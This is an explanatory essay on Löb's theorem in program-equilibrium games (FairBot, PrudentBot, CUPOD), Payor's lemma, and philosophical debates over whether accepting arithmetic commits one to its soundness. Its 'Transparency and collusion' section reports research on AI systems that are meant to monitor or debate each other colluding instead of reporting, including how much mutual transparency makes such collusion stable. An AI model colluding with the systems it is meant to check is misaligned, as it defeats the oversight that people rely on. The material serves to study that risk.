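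Now suppose that each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. One option is to submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit the same program of this kind, the programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that two programs of this kind defect against each other if their code differs in any detail. Running the other program to see what it does also fails, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

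Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Bob, who relied on Shady's word about his opponents, is a FairBot. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation, since each program's choice depends on finding a proof about the other. For *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do if they searched only for proofs up to a length limit. About 95 percent guessed that both would defect. The usual reason was an infinite regress, in which the first program has to prove that the second proves that the first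 proves, and so on.

Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Their code may differ, as long as both follow FairBot's rule. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if PA proves A.
2. □B → A, for the same reason.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
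4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Line 4 is self-trust about "A and B", and it is legitimate because PA proves it from the programs' code, as in the five-and-ten problem. No program's code could make 2 + 2 = 3 true, so PA cannot prove self-trust about that sentence this way.

The proof also does not assume that PA is sound. Soundness matters only for FairBot's safety. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one using PA plus the false axiom □⊥. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA and can therefore use the proof above. However, the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited by a program that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and otherwise defects. FairBot's system proves that this program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates and the program defects.

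When proof searches are limited, Critch's bounded theorem replaces Löb's, and two FairBots with a large enough limit still cooperate. Checking every possible proof would take far too long, but the programs can search in any order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once.

### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think that if this seems decent, it is because we imagine CooperateBot as a person. In their example, someone with a cold decides whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet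 nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with a program Y if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that Y cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that Y defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but only because the test uses a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA + Con(PA) can prove that PA has no such proof, but PA itself cannot, just as Shady could not say what Bob would do with the rock.

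Two PrudentBots cooperate by the following argument.

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects. PA + Con(PA) therefore proves that PA does not prove the opposite, and hence that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.
2. Each PrudentBot therefore passes the other's second test. PA can confirm this by checking the proof in line 1.
3. Only the first test remains, so PA proves "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
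4. Both cooperate, by Löb's theorem.

A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would defect against its own copies. Using an even stronger system for the second test, as long as it is sound, does no harm and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs.

Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this type have to check how the opponent treats some third program, even though this may seem clumsy. Suppose a program Y checks only what PA can prove about its opponent's move against Y itself, and PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with Y, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. Y cannot distinguish the two opponents, so it cooperates with both.

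No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent. For example, a program could cooperate only with programs that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot. It would defect against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one but leave open whether two copies cooperate. Their version uses the same system and the same limit of k symbols for both tests. To pass the second test, it needs a proof within k symbols that another search of k symbols fails, which leads back to the bounded consistency problem. Running the second test in PA + Con(PA) should avoid this difficulty, because that system has very short proofs that PA has no contradiction within a given length.

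### Programs that cooperate by default

Critch and colleagues also describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof, up to some length, that the other program will defect against it. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

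Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. If PA is sound, FairBot is never exploited, while CUPOD never exploits anyone. Let X be the statement "both defect". If PA proves X, each CUPOD finds a proof that the other will defect, so it defects. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped.

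Löb's theorem thus leads to whichever outcome the programs bring about when they find a proof of that outcome. What they would do without a proof does not affect these two matches, because the searches succeed.

The default does matter when a limited FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same limit. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but could not prove it. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, including in the programs' code, turns one search into the other. Duclaux and colleagues set up their formal system so that this swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which is impossible in a sound system.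 Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

A small change in what a program tries to prove can make it useless. Another program in the 2022 paper, DIMCID, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate. If PA proves that DIMCID defects, PA also proves the conditional, because "I cooperate" is false, and DIMCID then defects. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that DIMCID defects. This proof is spurious, like those about the $10 bill, and doesn't depend on the opponent's code.

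Critch and colleagues argue that companies and other institutions should replace policies like CUPOD's with policies like FairBot's before revealing their inner workings. They also draft a "cooperative affidavit", in which two institutions that have inspected each other sign a prediction that they will cooperate. The affidavit has no power of enforcement, but each side reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and cooperates because its own policies require it to.

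This advice assumes that an institution responds to a conclusion as reliably as a program does. Two people who each promise to cooperate unless they know the other will defect may well cooperate, because neither has a complete description of the other to use in a proof. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their results have no direct implications for human beings and would not be straightforward to apply even to governments or corporations.

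### Payor's lemma

Programs can also reach cooperation using Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma, which has a six-line proof, is that if a system proves □(□X → X) → X, then it also proves X.

1. X → (□X → X), because anything implies a true sentence.
2. □X → □(□X → X). Line 1 is provable, and the box passes through it.
3. □(□X → X) → X. This is the assumption of the lemma.
4. □X → X, from lines 2 and 3.
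5. □(□X → X), because line 4 is now a theorem, and theorems are provably provable.
6. X, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs no self-referential sentence, and as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes, it never uses the condition □X → □□X.

A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gave another short proof, using possible worlds. Here □X means "X is true in every world accessible from this one". Suppose that the lemma's assumption holds in every world but X is false in some world u. Then □(□X → X) is false in u, so □X is true and X is false in some world v accessible from u. Since X is false in v, the same reasoning gives a world accessible from v in which X is false. This contradicts □X being true in v.

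*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) applies the lemma to groups. Let X be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □X → X, meaning that if the group verifiably cooperates, then it does cooperate. The lemma assumes that verified trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate. The paper argues that a group that verifiably cooperates is also verifiably trustworthy, so by the assumption it cooperates. That makes the group trustworthy, and since the argument has just verified this, the group cooperates.

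Each member's program cooperates if PA proves the trustworthiness condition, □X → X, whereas a FairBot in the same group would require a proof of X itself. The trustworthiness condition is true even for a group of defectors if nobody can prove that they cooperate, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if PA also proves X. If PA is sound, the members therefore cooperate only when everyone does.

In PA, Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem have equivalent assumptions, but proving this equivalence requires Löb's theorem. The lemma is more useful for notions of proof that lack the condition □X → □□X. One example is Feferman's □ᶠ, which counts only proofs from a consistent part of the axioms. Payor's lemma holds for □ᶠ, but Löb's theorem does not, since PA proves □ᶠ⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥.

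However, the members lose their protection if they use □ᶠ instead of □. Suppose one member always defects. PA then refutes X and proves ¬□ᶠX, so it also proves □ᶠX → X. The other members therefore take the group to be trustworthy and cooperate with the defector.

People are interested in the lemma mainly because they hope to extend it to agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem can fail. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claims such a result in its title, but a note in the post endorses only some of its core intuitions. The LessWrong entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version as a possibility.

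### Transparency and collusion

Cooperation between the players is not always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other, for example by debating or monitoring each other's work. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both do better if both stay silent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means colluding.

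To study when collusion arises, they let players choose among eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, CUPOD and a FairBot with a limited search. The other four decide by simulating how the opponent treats particular programs. When every program can read its opponent's code, the game has equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

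They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies how its opponent treats CooperateBot.

In a second set of experiments, each program received a signal that gave only probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with was at or above a threshold, which measures its caution. Transparency ranged from 0, where the signal reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. At 0.5, the signal removes half of the uncertainty on average. The signals reflected either how similarly two programs behave or how similar their code is.

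For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

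Duclaux and colleagues conclude that people who design such checks should control how much the systems can learn about each other. They also prove that some kinds of information make no difference. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then mutual defection is the only stable outcome in which each player picks a single program, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. For example, testing a program on known inputs does not support cooperation if the program can behave differently in the real interaction.

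The exact thresholds are less certain than the general trend. FairBot's results against two of the simulating programs depend on how long certain proofs must be, which is unknown. The figures above assume that these proofs are too long for the limit. If they do fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation when the code is fully visible. But with partial information there is no longer a single threshold, because cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency at higher levels of caution. The experiments also involve only eight small programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect large language models to collude more as they learn more about each other, but have not tested this.

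## Whether a reasoner needs to trust its own proofs

Two FairBots cooperate without trusting their own proofs in general, because their code lets PA prove the one instance of □X → X they need. If every reasoner could do this, none would need to assert □X → X in other cases, and the ladders of systems, length limits and altered notions of proof would be unnecessary. Philosophers of mathematics have asked whether a person can accept PA without also accepting □X → X for every sentence X, and agent theorists have asked whether a program can do without this general trust when it must rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

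### Does accepting PA commit anyone to its soundness?

Feferman thought that people who accept a system have already accepted more than it proves. He wrote that Gödel's theorems point to larger and larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory" (quoted in Nicolai and Piazza, 2019, *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*). The larger systems come from adding claims of self-trust, as on the ladder. The philosopher Walter Dean later named this idea the implicit commitment thesis. It holds that anyone who accepts a system's axioms is also committed to certain statements in its language that the axioms do not prove.

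It seems odd to accept every axiom and rule of PA and still wonder whether PA proves something false. The obvious argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so everything PA proves is true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument relies on a theory of truth, so the commitment to this conclusion comes from PA and that theory together. He argues from certainty instead, where a person is mathematically certain of a claim if there is no mathematical reason to doubt it.

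1. It is certain that if PA's axioms hold and PA proves X, then X.
2. If "if A, then B" is certain and A is certain, then B is certain.
3. So if PA's axioms are certain, □X → X is certain.

Löb's theorem does not refute this argument, because certainty is not the same as provability in PA. Someone who is certain of PA can become certain of PA₁, the next system on the ladder, and then of PA₂. Each new certainty concerns the system below, so the argument never produces a system that trusts itself.

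Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, reach a similar conclusion from two assumptions that do not mention soundness.

- Suppose a very weak system proves that a fast procedure turns every proof in system S into a proof in system T. Then accepting T brings all the commitments of accepting S.
- Suppose the weak system proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S. Then accepting S brings a commitment to "for every n, φ(n)".

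For PA, the argument goes as follows.

1. For any particular p and n, PA proves "if p is the number of a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", by the same two cases as for short proofs.
2. Add all these sentences to PA's axioms. The longer list has the same theorems, and a fast procedure can replace each new axiom with its proof in PA.
3. By the second assumption, anyone who accepts the longer list is committed to "for every p and n, if p is the number of a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".
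4. By the first assumption, so is anyone who accepts PA.

The conclusion is self-trust about φ for all numbers at once. PA cannot prove this, for the same reason that it can prove its proofs reliable up to each fixed length but not for all lengths at once. Łełyk and Nicolai show that neither assumption alone has to lead beyond what PA proves, so a critic has to object to the combination. Line 4 seems to be the weak point. Someone who starts from PA accepts the new axioms only because PA proves them, and concluding from this that they all hold requires already trusting PA. The derivation shows where that trust is needed but gives a doubter little reason to adopt it.

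### People who stop at the system they accept

Dean objects that there are coherent reasons for accepting a system that do not support anything stronger. He calls such systems epistemically stable and gives two examples.

William Tait holds that primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA, captures exactly the finitist part of mathematics. But the kind of self-trust Łełyk and Nicolai derive is equivalent to all of PA's induction, even for a very weak system of arithmetic. With that much induction, one can define functions that are not primitive recursive, such as the Ackermann function, and Tait's finitist does not accept these. If accepting a system always brought this kind of self-trust, Tait's position would be impossible.

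Daniel Isaacson holds that PA proves exactly those truths that we can perceive directly from our concept of the natural numbers. He can still believe that PA is consistent, but he thinks seeing this requires ideas from outside arithmetic, so accepting PA is not enough.

Brauer replies that the argument from certainty needs a description of primitive recursive arithmetic as a whole that Tait's finitist can recognize as a list of things he accepts, and that the finitist has no such description. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, but defends a slightly weaker version that he thinks is enough for agents like us.

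Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise. They argue that everyone who accepts a system is committed to a "semantic core", which adds a truth predicate and principles such as "all the axioms are true". For PA, the core proves no new sentences of arithmetic. Any further commitment depends on why the person accepted the system. For example, someone who thinks induction holds for every property, including truth, can use induction on the length of proofs to show that all of PA's theorems are true. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, adds that Dean's definition of stability nearly contradicts the thesis, so no account could satisfy both as they stand. They become compatible if stability rules out only new statements in the system's own language and the thesis allows commitments in a richer one.

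This compromise may suit philosophers, but it does not help an agent. Because □X → X is a sentence of arithmetic, a core that adds no new arithmetic theorems provides self-trust only for the sentences PA already proves.

The argument from certainty is also hard to extend to people who merely have good reasons for their axioms. Brauer considers replacing "certain" with "justified". If someone is justified in believing the axioms, deduction would also justify believing whatever follows from them. Since nobody is justified in believing 0 = 1, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent system. This is a demanding standard, because Gottlob Frege had serious reasons for the axioms of his *Grundgesetze* but would not count as justified, since they turned out to be inconsistent.

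Others, including Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh, claim only that reasoners are entitled by default to trust themselves. One version of the argument is that mathematical inquiry presupposes consistent beliefs, so anyone doing it may assume that the system they believe is consistent. Brauer accepts such arguments but points out that entitlement is weaker than justification.

The two sides agree on the theorems, so another theorem of the same kind is unlikely to settle the dispute. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) argues that formal results favour Cezary Cieśliński's theory of believability over its main rivals as an account of these commitments. But the dispute with Dean depends on why people accept induction. If every good reason for accepting induction supports it for all meaningful properties, including truth, then PA's soundness follows and the thesis is right. But if some good reason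 supports it only for arithmetical properties, a person can accept PA for that reason without also accepting that PA is sound.

### What a mathematician can know about his own consistency

In a passage that Whittle (2017) quotes in *Proving Unprovability*, the philosopher Haim Gaifman imagines a mathematician who examines his own reasoning, realizes that a certain formal system captures his inferences, and infers that the system is consistent. The system cannot prove this. Gaifman concludes that self-reflection can't cover all of our reasoning, and that a computer that knows only what it can prove can't know that it is consistent.

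Brauer's argument makes this claim more exact. Suppose someone is certain that a formal system A proves all and only what is mathematically certain. Then A's axioms are certain, and so is A's consistency. A would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So a mathematician can be certain that each system he knowingly accepts is consistent, but he can't be certain that any such system contains everything he could be certain of.

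Whittle thinks Gaifman claims too much. Logicians have constructed languages that contain their own truth predicates by giving up other expectations, although Tarski's theorem once seemed to show that no reasonable language could do this. Whittle takes the same approach to provability. He adds a new predicate that is meant to express "provable in this theory", including the parts of the theory that use the predicate, and looks for theories that can prove their own consistency when it is stated with this predicate. Such theories must give up one of the derivability conditions or some classical logic. He avoids counting only proofs with no earlier disproof, because even Frege's inconsistent system would then count as consistent.

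Whittle's theories may show that Gaifman's remark is too broad, but an agent still has to connect the new predicate with the programs it inspects. The agent can state in ordinary arithmetic that its successor's program will output a proof of 0 = 1. If the agent's theory is a consistent formal system containing PA, and it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in the new sense, then it cannot also prove "if some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is provable in the new sense". Together, the two would prove the theory's consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel ruled out. So the agent cannot infer from its confidence in the new sense whether such a proof will turn up.

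### Would conditional trust be enough for an agent?

A mathematician can prove every theorem of PA without ever asserting that PA is sound. But an agent has to rely on proofs that it or its successor has not yet found, which is the main reason to think it needs to endorse its own future reasoning.

A LessWrong commenter doubted that a reasoner needs to trust its own proofs unconditionally. An agent can't prove that its own decisions are reliable, or that its successor's are, but it may be able to prove that if its own are reliable, so are its successor's. The commenter asked whether this was enough for all practical purposes, and whether Löb's theorem was just a formal way of showing that you can't prove you are sane.

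The reply was that an agent reasoning this way would be using a system that assumes its own consistency, and such a system is inconsistent. Another participant thought this missed the point, and the commenter agreed. The suggestion was to leave the axioms alone and change the rule for acting, so that the agent acts if it can prove "if I am consistent, this action is good".

Whether this works depends on what "I" means. If it means PA, the agent is in effect acting on proofs in PA + Con(PA), and a successor with the same rule would do the same. To approve that successor, the agent would have to trust proofs in PA + Con(PA) without having a stronger system of its own, so Löb's theorem prevents this as before.

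If "I" refers to the whole rule, the result is worse. Let R be the sentence "every action that passes my test is good", where an action b passes the test if PA proves "if R, then b is good". Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma.

1. Suppose PA proves "if R, then b is good". Then b passes the test.
2. If R is true, every action that passes the test is good, so b is good.
3. So if PA proves "if R, then b is good", then it is true that if R, then b is good.
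4. PA can carry out this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, it proves "if R, then b is good".
5. So b passes the test.

The argument applies to any action b, so a floodgate controller with this rule would approve opening the gate during a flood. The conditionals PA proves are true because their first part, R, is false. Their conditional form keeps PA consistent, but it doesn't prevent the controller from endangering the town.

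The commenter then suggested that the agent could refer to the consistency of an ideal version of itself with unlimited computing power. The reply was that consistency depends on axioms and rules, not on computing power. The commenter correctly pointed out that a limited prover might never reach a contradiction even if one exists, but this doesn't help with this test, because the argument takes only five lines and involves no contradiction.

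Part of the objection is correct, because an agent can accept a successor for being no worse than itself without concluding that either is safe. The acceptance rule that compares how many steps each program needs to lose works this way. To show that this is enough in general, someone would have to prove that such agents can also pursue goals without a deadline and accept successors that are clearly better than themselves. An example of a safe and better successor that every rule of this kind must reject would show that it is not enough.

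### People and learning systems

People do not draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and they can reach a conclusion without noticing that they have. The ten-line derivation therefore does not force them to believe anything.

Critch thinks people sometimes follow it anyway. He describes spending time with a group and feeling that "if this feeling checks out, we're all going to do the cooperative thing", where "checks out" plays the part of □. The feeling contains little besides the expectation of cooperation, so if the feeling checks out, the expectation does too. If the expectation checks out, he feels part of a team and wants to do his share, and he thinks the others are the same. So if the feeling checks out, they will cooperate. This is the content of the original feeling, so the feeling now seems true and checks out, and they cooperate.

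Critch estimates that about 40 percent of his own unreflective cooperation in groups rests on expecting others to cooperate, and that in about 10 percent of cases he goes through something like the whole proof. These figures come from introspection, and he stresses that Löb's theorem is not a theorem about people. Even when its assumptions roughly hold, the conclusion is only sometimes true.

His example also lacks the most dangerous part of the original argument. The step from "the expectation checks out" to cooperation describes how the group's members react, so it can be correct, as can the corresponding line for two FairBots. The risk for people is therefore mostly limited to self-fulfilling expectations, including the expectation that others will defect.

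An experiment could test the simpler half of Critch's claim by changing what people expect from each other while keeping their past behaviour the same. If cooperation changes with the expectations, people are not just repaying earlier cooperation. It would be much harder to find out whether they also go through the steps of the proof.

Demski is similarly cautious about the agents in Troll Bridge. He does not claim that such cases are common, and says that the ones that could matter for catastrophic risk might involve alien superintelligences playing tricks on human-made AI, which is not high on his list of concerns. He uses the puzzle to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently. He also does not count learning agents that do no logical reasoning as real cases of the problem. Such an agent may avoid the bridge because the troll punished it for crossing, without proving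 that crossing is bad. One could tell the two kinds of agent apart by keeping the rewards the same and changing only whether the Löbian argument is valid, which should affect only an agent that reasons about its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem applied to generative models

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, extends the theorem to generative models, which include language models and image generators, but his main result doesn't use it. He assumes that the mix of tasks is fixed and that a larger system can solve every task a smaller one could. The share of tasks solved then can't fall or exceed 100 percent, so the gains from further expansion must eventually shrink towards zero. This is true of any share that never falls, and it doesn't show when the gains will start to shrink. A series of systems could gain one percentage point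 at each step for 90 steps before that happened.

For the logical part, Majumdar assumes that a model's reasoning component is a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic. The model solves a logical task if this system proves or refutes the given sentence. By Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem, the system leaves some sentence undecided. Majumdar's conclusion that the model as a whole can't solve that task doesn't follow. By his own definitions, the tasks settled by proof are only part of what the model solves, so it might answer correctly in some other way. Different systems can also leave different sentences undecided, and a larger system may settle a sentence that a smaller one leaves undecided.

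Löb's theorem shows only that none of these systems can prove all its claims of self-trust, which already follows from Gödel's second theorem. Majumdar assumes that every system is consistent, so none of them can have full self-trust as an axiom, which the derivation of 2 + 2 = 3 requires.

The assumption is also doubtful for a model that writes ordinary text. Such a model may contradict itself in one answer and still reject 2 + 2 = 3 in the next, as a person would, so its assertions do not form a consistent formal system. The assumption is more plausible for a model that is allowed to assert only what a formal proof checker has accepted. Löb's theorem then limits what the checker's system can prove about itself, however large the model is.

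Majumdar reports no experiments. A direct test would be to have a model accept "if I can prove X, then X" for some false X, show it the Löb sentence for X, and see whether it becomes more willing to assert X. If it does not, the derivation poses little danger to that model, even if it endangers the formal systems the model can describe.
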